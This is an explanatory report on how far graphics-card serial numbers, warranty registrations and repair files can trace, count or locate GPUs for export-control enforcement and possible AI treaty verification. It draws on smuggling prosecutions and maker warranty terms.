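# Warranty registrations, serial numbers and repair returns as evidence of where graphics cards are

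## Who sells and guarantees a graphics card, and what its records are asked to show

A graphics card is a circuit board that carries a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that draws images on a computer's screen. The chip is also good at the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, so a card bought for games can also train and run AI models. Each card leaves the factory with its own serial number, which companies use after the sale to log which wholesaler received the card, check whether an owner's guarantee is valid, and open a file when a broken card comes back. A card's after-sale records are its shipment records by serial number, warranty registrations and repair files.

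Companies keep these records mostly to catch false claims and bad batches. The records are also patchy evidence of where cards are, and governments have started to want that evidence. An official registry of AI chips or location checks built into the chips could also provide it, but those need new law or new hardware, while the records already exist. How far can the records substitute for a registry or location checks?

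### From the GPU maker to the second owner

One RTX 5090, the top gaming card in the range that Nvidia launched in 2025, might start as a GPU that Nvidia designs and sells to a board partner. Board partners, such as ASUS, MSI, Gigabyte and Zotac, build and guarantee cards around another firm's chip. The card hasn't been built when Nvidia makes this sale, so Nvidia's records show only how many chips of each model it sold to each partner each month.

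Say the partner is MSI. MSI mounts the GPU on a board with memory, a cooler and power circuitry, gives the finished card a serial number, and prints that number on a label on the card and usually on the box too. It then ships the card, with many others, to a distributor for Germany, a wholesaler that supplies shops and system builders there. MSI now has a shipment record that pairs the serial number with the German distributor, and this is the first record that includes a location. In principle, it covers every card MSI sells through its official channel, regardless of what later owners do.

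The distributor sells the card to a shop in Munich, which sells it to a customer. The distributor and the shop both keep invoices, but they may not record the serial number. Some shops scan it at the till so that nobody can return a different, broken card on the same receipt, while others record only the model. Few shops care who the buyer is, but Micro Center, a chain of American computer shops, is an exception. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) reports that the chain asks these buyers for identification and a declaration that they will not export the card. The paperwork follows federal guidance against diversion (the re-routing of goods to buyers who are not allowed to have them), though no federal rule appears to require the declaration. The form helps trace a card only if the shop files it with the serial number.

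The owner can now register the warranty on MSI's website by entering the serial number and some personal details. This may be MSI's first link between the card and a person who uses it, and it exists only if the owner registers.

If the card fails, the owner asks for a return merchandise authorization (RMA), which is both the permission to send the card back and the file opened for the return. Who handles the claim depends on who guarantees the card. NVIDIA's *Product Warranties* page directs owners of partner-built GeForce cards (GeForce is Nvidia's gaming line) to the partner, while Nvidia covers the Founders Edition cards that carry its own brand. Anyone who wanted the claims for every RTX 5090 would therefore have to go to each partner as well as Nvidia. The page also directs owners of Nvidia products in general to try their local distributor or reseller first. If the Munich customer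 does the same with the MSI card, the file may begin in the shop's system, and MSI may receive a return from the shop, with the shop's address on it.

Two years later, the owner sells the card online to someone in Warsaw, and nobody in the official chain hears about the sale. The marketplace has the advertisement and the payment on file, but seldom the serial number. MSI's records will keep showing the card in Germany until the second owner registers it or claims a repair.

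Many second owners will never contact MSI, especially if the guarantee has run out or doesn't apply in the new country. They can use an independent repairer, who has no reason to report the repair to MSI. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware review outlet, found repair shops in China that salvage silicon from the dead boards of banned GPUs. This makes it harder to track GPUs by serial number, because the number on the label belongs to the card and stays with the old board if a repairer moves the GPU to another one.

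### A data-centre GPU inside a server

Server makers such as Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro build data-centre GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 into complete machines. They usually guarantee the whole machine, so a customer with a failed H100 calls the server maker. Nvidia also sells servers under its own name, and for those it is both the GPU supplier and the server maker. Consistent with this arrangement, Nvidia's public list of products with warranty information includes gaming cards, workstation cards and small developer kits, but not the H100.

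The buyer here is a business that may order hundreds of GPUs at once, and the seller asks questions that a shop does not, especially who will use the machines and in which country. The resulting file often can't establish where the GPUs are, because the buyer supplies the answers.

The Wire China, reporting on a US smuggling investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, described a $55.6 million order with Lenovo for 300 baseboards, each carrying eight GPUs, for a total of 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. The buyer falsely told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. Agents of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, detained the goods in Atlanta. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* similarly reports that a supplier received an "End User Certification" naming another company as the user, while,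 according to prosecutors, the defendants' messages showed a plan to ship to China through Thailand.

A gaming card's record contains little information because nobody asks the buyer for much. A server's record contains more, but some of it is only what the buyer reported. The server maker may learn more later if the owner asks for a replacement part, because the part has to reach the machine. A false address in Thailand would not get it to a broken server in Shenzhen.

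### Why governments care where gaming cards are

The United States has required a licence to export the most powerful data-centre GPUs to China since October 2022, and in October 2023 it extended the rule to the fastest gaming cards. BIS scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that scores 4,800 or more is controlled even if its maker never meant it for data centres. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 5,280. The RTX 5090 is faster and also exceeds the threshold.

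Shops in China sold the RTX 4090 lawfully for about a year before the revision took effect, so a 4090 recorded in Shanghai may have got there legally. An RTX 5090 recorded there needs more explanation, because that card came out in January 2025, when the control was already in place.

Both cards came up in a prosecution in the autumn of 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling servers containing American GPUs to China. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege Lui and others used the company, EarthMade Computer, to buy restricted servers between 2023 and 2024, sent them through Malaysia and Singapore, and filed false papers that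 named permitted users and destinations. EarthMade took in more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024.

Connor (2026), in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named*, reported that prosecutors named the two gaming cards in the case. That does not mean the case involved $300 million of gaming cards. One order in the indictment was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. That is far more than a server full of RTX 4090s should cost and looks like the price of data-centre hardware. The RTX 5090 also went on sale only after the alleged scheme had ended, so prosecutors may have named it as an example of a controlled product rather than as something that was shipped.

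An earlier case is better evidence that gaming cards travel this way. According to court documents cited in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*, a shipment that US customs checked in December 2024 held export-restricted chips, including H100s and RTX 4090s. The exporter, a California company called ALX Solutions, had sent goods to shipping firms in Singapore and Malaysia, but its money came from companies in Hong Kong and China.

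Location evidence is now used to enforce export controls, and could in future be used to verify a treaty. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how states could check one another's compliance with limits on AI, and locating the computers was the first of their three example goals. They would track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres. One reason is that hidden sites may be hard to detect and a developer can spread AI training over many small sites, a possibility Rahman (2026) examined in detail in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Another is that the chip supply chain is narrow, so a few checkpoints cover most of it.

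That last argument is much weaker for gaming cards. Very few factories make advanced chips, but a great many shops sell RTX 5090s, and the cards can then be resold second-hand. Scher and Thiergart would probably leave out most of these cards, since they expect a treaty to single out certain products as "AI chips" and ignore the rest, as US export controls do. But a treaty that borrowed the American threshold would cover the RTX 4090 and everything faster. No one has ever counted these cards where they are used, so after-sale records would be one of the few places for inspectors to start.

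### Three tasks

People who say that records could "locate GPUs" may mean any of three tasks, and a record that is excellent for one can be useless for another.

*Tracing* means starting from a card's serial number and finding out who first bought it and whose hands it passed through. A customs officer who opens a crate and reads the label on a card, for example, needs a record of that particular card. Repackaging makes tracing harder but not impossible, because the labels on the hardware can survive even when the box labels are gone. Kovar mentions another case, involving over $2.5 billion of servers, in which a company allegedly repackaged the machines before they went on to China.

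*Estimating* means working out how many cards of some model are in a region, without tracing individual cards. Suppose a board partner has 300 warranty registrations for the RTX 5090 from one country. If one owner in ten registers, the country holds about 3,000 of that partner's RTX 5090s. If one in fifty does, it holds about 15,000. Counting registrations is easier than determining coverage, which is the share of the cards actually in a place that appear in the record.

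*Searching* means looking for an unreported concentration of cards, held by one owner or at one site, that is large enough to matter for training AI models. The size that counts as large enough is a policy choice. One proposal that Rahman discusses would make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The searcher has no serial number to start from, and a good national estimate helps little, because 3,000 cards in a country could belong to 3,000 gamers or to one company.

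### Four meanings of "location"

The EarthMade allegations show that "location" can mean several things. According to them, EarthMade bought the 27 servers as an American company and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that they had gone on to a buyer based in China. The seller's file, the freight papers and the official's notes could each list a different country, and each could accurately record what its author knew. It therefore helps to specify which kind of location a record can show.

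| Kind of location | Record that comes closest | What commonly spoils it |
|---|---|---|
| Region of first sale | The board partner's shipment record | A trader exports the card a week later |
| Country where the card is now | A warranty registration or an RMA file | The owner never contacts the maker, or does so through someone abroad |
| Address | The return address on an RMA file | The address belongs to a shop or a freight company |
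| Owner | A warranty registration, or for a server the end-user certificate | The name is a front company's or a previous owner's |

A card's owner and its location have to be established separately. An investigator may know that the owner is a company with a registered office in Hong Kong but not know which building holds its cards. A return address may lead to a warehouse that stores goods for fifty clients, without showing which of them owns the card. Every entry also has a date, and what a registration recorded in 2023 may no longer be accurate.

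Different users need different details from these records. An official needs the country and the date to suspect an export violation, and also needs names to prosecute someone. A treaty inspector who wants to count cards in person needs an address. An analyst who only wants to know how many RTX 5090s have reached China needs neither names nor addresses, but region of first sale will badly mislead them because it places every smuggled card in the country it was smuggled out of.

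## From a serial number to a production lot and a regional distributor

A maker may be able to use a card's serial number to look up the region where the card was first sold, even if the owner never registered or returned it. Someone has to find the right number on the card, work out which company issued it, and get that company to search its records.

### The identifiers on a card

Unlike a serial number, a part number belongs to a model or one version of it, so thousands of cards can share it. The version sometimes narrows down a card's origin. EVGA, a board partner that left the graphics card business in 2022, ended part numbers in KR for general retail and KB for the American chain Best Buy, according to a thread on its forum (ssateneth, 2019, *Decoding EVGA Serial number*).

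To find the serial number, ASUS's *How to find serial number and PPID* directs owners to the back of the card or a label on its side, and Intel's *How To Identify the Product ID and Serial Number* directs them to a QR code. The labels on the card and the box aren't always interchangeable. MSI asks owners registering a product for a check code that appears only on the product, so the box alone isn't enough to register a card.

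ASUS cards also have an 11-digit code, the PPID, on a separate label near the edge connector (the strip of gold contacts that plugs into the computer). SlashGear's *How To Find Your GPU's Serial Number* says that a PPID covers more than one card and that a maker may ask for it when recalling a batch. If that is right, the PPID is the closest thing to a lot number that an outsider can read off a card.

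Nvidia's drivers include nvidia-smi, a program that lists the GPUs in a machine. According to Nvidia, it can report the serial number printed on the board, part numbers for the board and the GPU, and a UUID (universally unique identifier) for each GPU. The UUID does not appear on any label on the board. GPUs on the same board may share a serial number, but each has its own UUID.

This works well for data-centre hardware. NVIDIA (2023) describes how an operator can also get serial numbers from a server's management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the machine. Some controllers also return a production date. An inspector could therefore check the serial numbers of a hall full of GPUs against a supplier's list without opening every server. But the operator runs the software, so the inspector should also check some labels by eye.

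Serial numbers are harder to get from gaming cards, though some do show them. Nvidia's documentation warns that the program gives very limited information for most GeForce cards. A participant in the forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers* looked through output that people had posted online and concluded that GeForce boards always show "N/A" in place of a serial number. But another thread, *Obtaining Nvidia GPU S/N via linux cli* (2020), includes output with serial numbers for two GTX 1080 gaming cards. Both numbers start with 0322, much like some that Nvidia gives its own data-centre boards, so Nvidia may have built these cards itself. Perhaps Nvidia writes the serial number into its own boards and most of its partners don't.

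An owner of a partner-built card can be unable to find its serial number. The owner who started *Unable to Locate Serial Number for ASUS RTX 4090 GPU* took the card apart without finding a label, and two diagnostic programs didn't show a number either. ASUS may have its own way to identify such a card, but an outside investigator would need the box or a receipt that lists the number.

| Identifier | What it identifies | After resale | If the box is lost | If the card's label wears off |
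|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number on the card | One card | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| Serial number on the box | One card | Survives if the seller kept the box | Lost | Survives |
| Part number | A model or version | Survives | Survives | Software may still show it |
| PPID on an ASUS card | Apparently a batch | Survives | Survives | Survives if it has its own label |
| Serial number in software | One board | Survives | Survives | Survives, but most gaming cards show none |
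| UUID | One GPU | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The UUID looks like the best of these because it doesn't depend on a printed label or a box. But it only helps if someone recorded it with the serial number before the card was sold. A board partner could do that when it tests a finished card, but it's unclear whether any do.

### What the serial number encodes

Each brand has its own serial number format, and how much an outsider can read from it varies a lot. ASUS's *Serial Number Locator*, last updated in 2014, gives a rule for graphics cards in which the first character is the last digit of the year and the second is the month, with A, B and C for October, November and December. A serial number that starts with 5B would mean November 2015 or November 2025. The card's model usually settles which, since some models, such as the RTX 5090, didn't exist in 2015. The rule doesn't identify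 the factory or country, and it doesn't fit every ASUS card, because owners have also reported serial numbers that start with a letter for the year.

Gigabyte's format is more precise about the date. A reply in the forum thread *Gigabyte warranty* quotes the company's rule that the first four digits after "SN" are the year and week of manufacture. The example, "4719331822101 SN082540084966", is a product from week 25 of 2008. The 13 digits before "SN" have the form of a retail barcode, which all units of a model share, so they cannot distinguish cards of the same model.

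EVGA packed in much more. In the thread that ssateneth started, a forum moderator broke the 16-digit number down as follows:

- digits 1 and 2: year of manufacture
- digit 3: type of product (1 for a graphics card)
- digits 4 and 5: factory
- digit 6: length of warranty
- digits 7 to 10: part number
- digit 11: region sold
- digits 12 to 16: running sequence

EVGA staff replied that this breakdown was nearly right, but that product lines differed and cards from the returns process followed a slightly different pattern. A later user objected that, by this scheme, their own card had a zero-year warranty. The breakdown is therefore a good guide to an EVGA card, but it would be a mistake to rest a legal case on it.

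The region digit is the only part of any of these formats that relates directly to where a card was sold, but one digit can distinguish at most ten regions. The digit also presumably reflects where EVGA intended to sell the card when it assigned the number. If EVGA later sent a pallet somewhere else, only the shipment record would show the change.

Guessing at an undocumented serial number format is risky. In several of Nvidia's published examples, the fourth to seventh digits look like a week and a year, so 1565019031035 would come from week 50 of 2019. But the same reading would date 0321719078904 to 2019, and Nvidia's sample output gives that board a production date of April 2021. The sample may be made up, or this reading of the digits may be wrong.

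An outsider who decodes a serial number can learn a date, sometimes the factory, and occasionally the sales region. Only the maker's database contains the exact lot, the day the card left the warehouse, and the company that received it.

### The lookup, step by step

Suppose a customs officer finds a Gigabyte RTX 5090 whose serial number starts with 2514. The officer first has to confirm which company issued the serial number. That is easy for this card, but professional cards often carry a computer maker's label instead. PNY, which sells Nvidia's Quadro workstation cards, tells owners that its own serial numbers have 18 characters and start with P. It doesn't support cards with Dell, HP or Lenovo labels and refers their owners to those companies. An officer who asks the wrong company may get no match and wrongly conclude that the number is fake.

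If the 2008 format still applies, 2514 in the serial number means week 14 of 2025. Gigabyte could have made several production lots that week, so the officer needs the company's production records to tell which one the card belongs to.

There is good evidence that makers can date each unit. Under GIGABYTE's *Warranty* terms, if an owner has no valid proof of purchase, the warranty runs from the manufacturing date given by the serial number. MSI's *How to check the status of my warranty* has the same rule. A GIGABYTE warranty card for desktop computers refers to the manufacturing date "as recorded by" the company, which suggests that the date is kept in a database as well as in a code on the label.

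The link from each date to a lot is an inference, and the best support for it comes from a different product. ManualsLib's *3.3 SKU S/N Format (10 digit format)* reproduces HP's explanation of a serial number that contains the country, factory site, year and week, followed by a sequence number that identifies the unit within its lot. HP describes the sequence number as essential for tracking units it has shipped, invoiced, repaired or taken back. Graphics card makers have the same need, because they would otherwise have to recall every card of a model over one bad batch of memory chips.

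The third step is to find the shipment date, and EVGA is the clearest case. Its transferable warranty ran from the date the card originally shipped from an EVGA store. A staff member explained in *Notice of Stolen EVGA GeForce RTX 30-Series Graphics Cards* (2021) that cards stolen before EVGA sold them had no shipment date, so their warranty had never started, and indicated that the same was true of cards meant for its trade partners. EVGA almost certainly needed a shipment date for each serial number to apply this rule.

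It's less clear whether Gigabyte and MSI keep a shipment date for each card. When an invoice is missing, they start the warranty from the manufacturing date. This doesn't show that they lack shipment dates, because an earlier start also ends the warranty sooner, which saves them money.

MSI provides the best evidence for the last step, finding the distributor. MSI's *Official Product Serial Number Validation* lets a shopper enter the serial number from a box to check whether MSI's authorized distributors imported the item into the shopper's country or region. The results come from MSI's regional import records, so MSI must be able to link many individual serial numbers to a region, though it warns that the records may be incomplete or out of date.

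MSI doesn't promise that its tool will name the distributor, but it's a fairly safe inference that MSI stores the name for each card. MSI has to invoice somebody for the shipment, and it would be strange for the company to know that an authorized partner imported a card but not which partner.

A manufacturer can often trace a card only as far as the distributor. In *How to check a product's warranty status*, Zotac asks owners for the purchase date, an invoice and the country of purchase as well as the serial number. It wouldn't need to ask if it knew when and where each card reached a customer. To find the shop that sold a card, the officer has to ask the distributor, whose invoices may not list serial numbers.

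Outsiders can't do the whole lookup themselves. MSI's terms forbid automated and bulk searches and classify its distribution information as a trade secret. EVGA staff deleted the serial numbers that ssateneth had posted because publishing them could cause problems for the company. A researcher can check a card or two with a public tool but needs the maker's help to check a crate of 200.

### One lot, several distributors

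A board partner that knows a card's lot may still not know which distributor received the card. Suppose the partner sends 300 cards from a lot of 600 to a German distributor, 200 to a Dutch one and 100 to one in Singapore. If it recorded only how many cards went to each distributor, a card picked at random from the lot has a 50% chance of having gone to Germany, 33% to the Netherlands and 17% to Singapore, which is not enough evidence to accuse anyone.

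If warehouse staff scanned every card, or scanned every carton and had a list of the cards inside, the records show exactly which distributor received each card. If the records are partial, neighbouring serial numbers can help. If cards 340 and 360 in the lot both went to the Dutch distributor, card 350 probably did too, as long as the warehouse packed the cards in order. Cards that the factory pulled out for repair and packed later would be out of order.

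Makers have good reason to split lots like this, though how often they do is not public. A new card sells in dozens of countries at once, and if a factory filled one country's orders before starting on the next, the other countries would have to wait. Even small markets can have many sellers. TechPowerUp published a statement in which MSI recommended ten authorized sellers to customers in the Netherlands and Belgium. Some of them may share a distributor, so ten sellers doesn't necessarily mean ten shipments, but one lot could easily be spread over several of the sellers.

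### A card in China with a record from somewhere else

Tom's Hardware's *MSI fervently denies RTX 5090 sales in China* reports on a photograph posted on Reddit of pallets of MSI RTX 5090s in a street in China. MSI responded that it doesn't sell the card there, and that it had confirmed through its global serial number tracking that the cards were parallel imports. A parallel import is a genuine card sold in a region by someone outside the maker's authorized channel.

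Only a photograph showed that these pallets of RTX 5090 cards were in China. MSI sells the RTX 5090 in the United States, Europe and some Asia-Pacific markets. If it did trace these cards, its records would have placed them in one of those markets, and an analyst counting cards by shipment record would have counted them there.

MSI had an interest in giving this answer, since the alternative was that it had broken export controls. The report doesn't mention which serial numbers MSI checked, how it got them, or which region they came from. The explanation is still plausible, because traders have moved many other restricted GPUs into China through third countries.

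The result would still help an investigator work out how a card came to be in mainland China. MSI has many of its factories there, so the card might have leaked straight from a production line instead of arriving as a parallel import. A leaked card should have a production record but no shipment record, while a parallel import should have both. The shipment record would also show which distributor's customers the investigator should question first.

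### When the number and the hardware part company

All of this assumes that the number on a card is readable and belongs to the hardware underneath it. *Nvidia rejects RTX 5090 warranty claim because the card's serial number faded* (TechSpot, September 2026) reports on an RTX 5090 Founders Edition whose owner sent it to Nvidia because of black-screen crashes. Nvidia kept the card for more than a month and returned it unrepaired, later explaining that it couldn't read the serial number. The owner had the original box and proof of purchase, and denied having altered the card.

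Nvidia prints the serial number in grey on the metal bracket at the end of these cards. Several other owners described the same fading, and PC Gamer found it on its own RTX 5080 Founders Edition. At least one owner reported that Nvidia approved a claim despite a faded number, so the company may sometimes accept other evidence. These few accounts, mostly from Reddit, don't establish how common the fading is or what causes it.

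A faded serial number is a bigger problem for a customs officer than for Nvidia. Nvidia can ask the owner for a receipt, while a smuggler's crate may contain neither receipts nor original boxes. A card with a worn label is also less likely to leave a useful trace in repair records. Gigabyte, for example, refuses warranty service when the serial number is missing, is unidentifiable or doesn't match the product, and sends the owner back to the shop.

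In December 2024, Reuters' *US' commerce dept asks Nvidia to probe how chips ended up* relayed a report by The Information that smugglers had also duplicated serial numbers on servers. A serial number that matches the maker's records therefore doesn't prove that the server is the original.

When someone moves a GPU to another board, the genuine serial number stays on the old one. Tom's Hardware's *Retailer ships RTX 5090 with missing GPU and memory chips to customer* describes a buyer who ordered an MSI RTX 5090 from Amazon in France in July 2025. The box looked sealed, but the card didn't power up because someone had removed the GPU and memory chips. The article adds that workshops in China transplant RTX 5090 GPUs and memory onto slimmer cards that fit AI servers, and that at least some of these parts are probably stolen.

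Nobody has established where the GPU from the French order went. But if it ended up in a Chinese server, MSI's shipment record would still correctly show that the card had gone to its European distributor. The buyer could also send the empty board to MSI for repair, which would add a recent French address to the file. These records would be accurate for the board but would give the wrong location for the GPU, which is the part that trains AI models.

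The GPU's new board might have a new serial number or none. Nvidia defines the UUID as an identifier of the GPU, so it might still identify the chip, but it's uncertain whether the UUID stays the same after the chip is moved. Even if it does, the investigator would need an old record linking it to the French card, and access to the running server to read the UUID.

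## What warranty registration and regional warranty terms record

After a card reaches the distributor, its maker may hear nothing more about it until an owner registers it or requests warranty service. The warranty terms strongly influence which owners do so, because they determine what an owner gains by registering and deny some owners any service, including many who would use gaming cards for AI.

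### What an owner gains by registering

ASUS, MSI, Gigabyte, Zotac, PNY and Nvidia don't require registration for the basic warranty on a new card, which usually lasts three years. Gigabyte mentions registration in the first line of its terms, but later says that the warranty is the same whether or not the owner registers. An owner who keeps the receipt therefore loses nothing by not registering, unless the maker offers something extra for doing so.

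Manufacturers that reward registration usually offer a longer warranty. GIGABYTE covers some Aorus cards for up to four years if the owner opens an account and registers within 30 days. ZOTAC gives European owners of recent cards five years instead of three if they register by the same deadline. Founders Edition cards come with a three-year warranty and no bonus for registering, according to NVIDIA's *Graphics Cards Warranty Information*.

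ASUS packs a *VGA Warranty Card* with its graphics cards. The owner fills in a name, address, phone number and email, the dealer's details, the purchase date and the serial number. ASUS asks the owner to keep the form instead of sending it in, and may ask to see it before a repair, so ASUS gets no information from the form before then.

Temporary offers can distort registration counts. ASUS's *Extended Warranty* scheme for Malaysia gave buyers a fourth year of warranty if they registered within three months, but only for purchases between December 2023 and December 2024. ASUS's Malaysian registrations may well have jumped during that period. Because smugglers send GPUs through Malaysia, an analyst could easily mistake such a jump for a surge of cards into the country.

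Zotac has also changed its American warranty terms. Zotac's *Announcing automatic product registration and warranty extension on graphics cards* describes a two-year warranty, with a third year for owners who registered within 30 days. From July 2022, Zotac's own online shop registered new graphics cards automatically, so registrations from then on should include almost all of that shop's customers but a smaller share of other shops' customers. By March 2026, Zotac was giving all American buyers three years without requiring registration. A fall in registrations after that change would therefore be weak evidence that Zotac was selling fewer cards.

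GIGABYTE's *Graphics Card* terms also limit each account to registering two cards of the same model for the extended warranty within a year of purchase. A company with 64 identical cards would have to leave 62 unregistered or spread all 64 over 32 accounts, so no single account would show the full number.

| Maker | Registration needed for basic warranty? | What it earns | Deadline | Data asked for | Second owner | Region limit |
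|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS | No | A fourth year in the Malaysian offer | 3 months in Malaysia | Proof of purchase in Malaysia | Unclear, but excludes cards sold as used | Country of purchase |
| MSI | No | Easier service requests | None given | Serial number, check code, personal details, invoice | Not stated | No service outside the region |
| GIGABYTE | No | A longer warranty on some models | 30 days | Member account, receipt | May exclude used cards | Local warranty |
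| ZOTAC, US | No | Nothing listed | None | No registration step | Excluded | Bought from authorized US sellers |
| ZOTAC, Europe | No | Two more years on recent cards | 30 days | Online form, with consent to data collection | Used cards excluded | Terms vary by region |
| PNY, Europe | No | Nothing listed | None given | Product details, serial number, proof of purchase | Not stated | Not stated |
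| NVIDIA, Founders Edition | No | Nothing listed | None | No registration step | Excluded | Not stated |

If an owner has to register a card within 30 days of buying it, the registration mostly shows where the card was in that first month. A trader might buy a card in Singapore, register it there and sell it in Shenzhen six weeks later. The registration would add the trader's name to the file, which could be valuable, but it would still place the card in Singapore.

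The receipt may be more informative than the registration form because it can identify the shop that sold the card, not just the distributor. Gigabyte requires owners to upload a dated receipt from an authorized seller when they register, with the seller's name legible. AMD, which makes the rival Radeon GPUs, asks for less when someone makes a warranty claim on a card bought from its own website. It requires the part number and serial number, but only sometimes proof of purchase.

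Second-hand buyers have less reason to contact the maker, because many warranties exclude them. EVGA's warranty was an exception. Its *Graphics Cards* terms for purchases from May 2018 made the warranty transferable, covering second-hand buyers and even cards from unauthorized sellers. EVGA's records are therefore more likely than most makers' to list a card's second owner, but they include no RTX 4090s.

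### How a refused claim can locate a card

A maker honours a regional warranty only in the country or region where it officially sold the card. MSI gives its laptops and handheld PCs a 12-month international warranty but offers no cross-region warranty or repair service for graphics cards. ASUS limits its warranty to the country of purchase and warns that some countries may require proof of proper importation. Intel has a separate warranty document for its Arc graphics cards in China.

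Regional warranty limits can produce evidence of where a card has gone. Suppose MSI ships an RTX 5090 to a Dutch distributor, and a year later someone in São Paulo asks MSI's Brazilian office to repair it. The office has to check where MSI sold the card, so it looks up the serial number, finds that the card went to the Netherlands, and refuses the repair. MSI now has dated evidence that the card is in Brazil, even though it didn't repair it.

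An enquiry from a customer the maker turned away is useful evidence of where a card is only if the office files it under the card's serial number. Makers have less reason to record these enquiries than to record repairs, which they may have to guarantee, and it's unclear how many do.

An online status check is weaker evidence. GIGABYTE lets anyone check a warranty with a serial number and no account, and MSI's check is similar. Websites commonly log the visitor's internet address, which gives a rough location, but the visitor may not have the card. A buyer in Warsaw might check the number from a photograph while the card is still in Munich. A VPN (a service that routes traffic through another computer) can also make the visitor appear to be in a different country.

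Even a confirmed claim from outside the region can have an explanation other than smuggling. People take computers with them when they emigrate, and some shops sell abroad. MSI applies the warranty terms of the country or region where an online shop processes the sale, so someone in Chile who orders from an American shop could have a card with American warranty terms.

Moves within a region are less likely to show up. If the maker treats Germany and Poland as one region, its staff may have no reason to notice that a card sold in Munich is now in Warsaw. ASUS's country-of-purchase rule should reveal more of these moves if local offices enforce it.

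An owner can also hide the move. Zotac won't send a repaired American card to an address outside the United States, to a post office box or to a military address. An owner in Shenzhen could still route the card through a friend or freight company in California. If Zotac accepted the claim, its file would show a recent American address for a card that normally runs in China.

### Official and imported cards in mainland China

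MSI (2025) denied selling the RTX 5090 in China and named the two versions it sold there, the RTX 5090 D and RTX 5090 D V2, which were designed for the Chinese market. It also said it would not provide a warranty, repairs or technical support in China for an imported RTX 5090.

MSI said the serial numbers it traced led mainly to overseas retail markets. Chinese owners may have given MSI some of those numbers when they checked their warranties or asked for repairs. If so, the regional rule helped MSI learn about cards it had never sold in China.

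The same rule discourages most of those owners from getting in touch. Suppose Denver and Shenzhen each have 1,000 MSI RTX 5090s, and 40 fail in each city in a year. In Denver, 30 owners contact MSI. In Shenzhen, only two do, because the others expect a refusal. An analyst who assumed that owners in both cities contact MSI at the same rate would estimate that Shenzhen has about 67 cards. The two enquiries would still be good evidence that some RTX 5090s had reached Shenzhen, but a poor basis for estimating how many.

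Graphics cards sold officially in China typically come with *quanguo lianbao*, the maker's nationwide warranty. Sellers of imported cards often offer their own guarantee instead, called *dianbao*, or shop warranty. The shop decides how long it lasts and what it covers, within the limits of consumer law, and the buyer has to trust that the shop will still be in business if the card breaks.

When a customer returns a faulty imported card, the shop can replace it from stock or pay one of the independent repairers that GamersNexus found in China, and the maker won't learn of it either way. The shop might instead return the card to its supplier in Singapore, for example, which could pass it to the maker as a local claim. The maker would then have two records of the card in Singapore, one from the original shipment and one from the repair, even if the card spent all the time between in Shenzhen.

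Some buyers are willing to give up the manufacturer's warranty. TweakTown's *Sanctioned GeForce RTX 5090 makes its way to a Chinese auction site* described a Zotac RTX 5090 listed for over $4,000 despite the limits on its warranty. It also reported that Chinese shoppers were travelling to nearby countries to buy the cards and resell them at home.

Other buyers may not know their card is an import. TweakTown's *Popular Chinese retailer JD briefly listed banned RTX 5090* reported on a storefront called the "AI Hardware JD Self-Operated Zone" on JD.com, a large Chinese shopping site. A hardware leaker identified it as a third-party seller, despite its name, with a history of selling unofficial Nvidia cards. A buyer who believed JD ran the store might well go to the manufacturer when the card failed. Such buyers could therefore provide better evidence of where cards are than the traders and companies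 that knowingly buy imports.

Peddie reported in *Second best not good enough, says China* that Chinese customs told card makers in May 2026 it would no longer approve imports of the RTX 5090 D V2. Peddie expected gamers to switch to the slower RTX 5080. If some buyers choose smuggled RTX 5090s instead, the makers' Chinese warranty records will cover a smaller share of the country's fastest gaming cards.

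### Who hears from the owner under consumer law

In the European Union, a consumer with a faulty new card usually has two guarantees, a voluntary one from the maker and a legal one from the seller. The legal guarantee comes from national laws that implement the EU's 2019 Sale of Goods Directive, which makes the seller liable for faults that existed at delivery and appear within two years. For at least the first year, the law normally presumes that the fault existed at delivery. The consumer can ask the shop for a free repair or replacement without going to the maker.

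Makers often encourage owners to take warranty claims to the dealer first. ASUS tells owners to do this, and ZOTAC asks European owners to do so during the standard warranty if they can. For PNY cards in Europe, the distributor handles warranty claims for the first 12 months. An investigator looking for a card's owner might therefore need records from the maker, the distributor and the shop.

Suppose someone in Vienna bought a Zotac RTX 5090 in March 2025 and registered it on time. Zotac would have the owner's details from the registration, but until March 2027 the owner would normally take a faulty card back to the shop. In the third year the owner could go directly to Zotac, and in the fourth and fifth years would have to under Zotac's terms. If the owner moved house in 2026, Zotac might not find out until 2027 or later.

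The EU guarantee protects consumers, so it generally doesn't cover a company that buys 200 cards for its business. The company has to rely on its contract with the supplier or on the maker's warranty, if the warranty covers business use. Claims can also pass through shops because the maker sends customers there. PNY's *Graphics Cards Products* (2018) told customers in Asia to contact the seller or an authorized distributor in their country.

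The main US federal law on consumer product warranties is the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975, which distinguishes "full" warranties from "limited" ones. Under the Federal Trade Commission's rules, a company can't make a full warranty conditional on the buyer returning a registration card, but it can do so for a limited warranty if it discloses the condition.

Graphics card makers generally offer limited warranties, so federal law leaves them fairly free to require registration. California is stricter and requires makers that use registration forms to tell buyers that failing to return one doesn't diminish their warranty rights. Zotac's old terms, which gave unregistered owners one year less, are hard to reconcile with that notice. The California rule may have been a reason to give everyone three years, but offering everyone the same warranty is also simpler to run.

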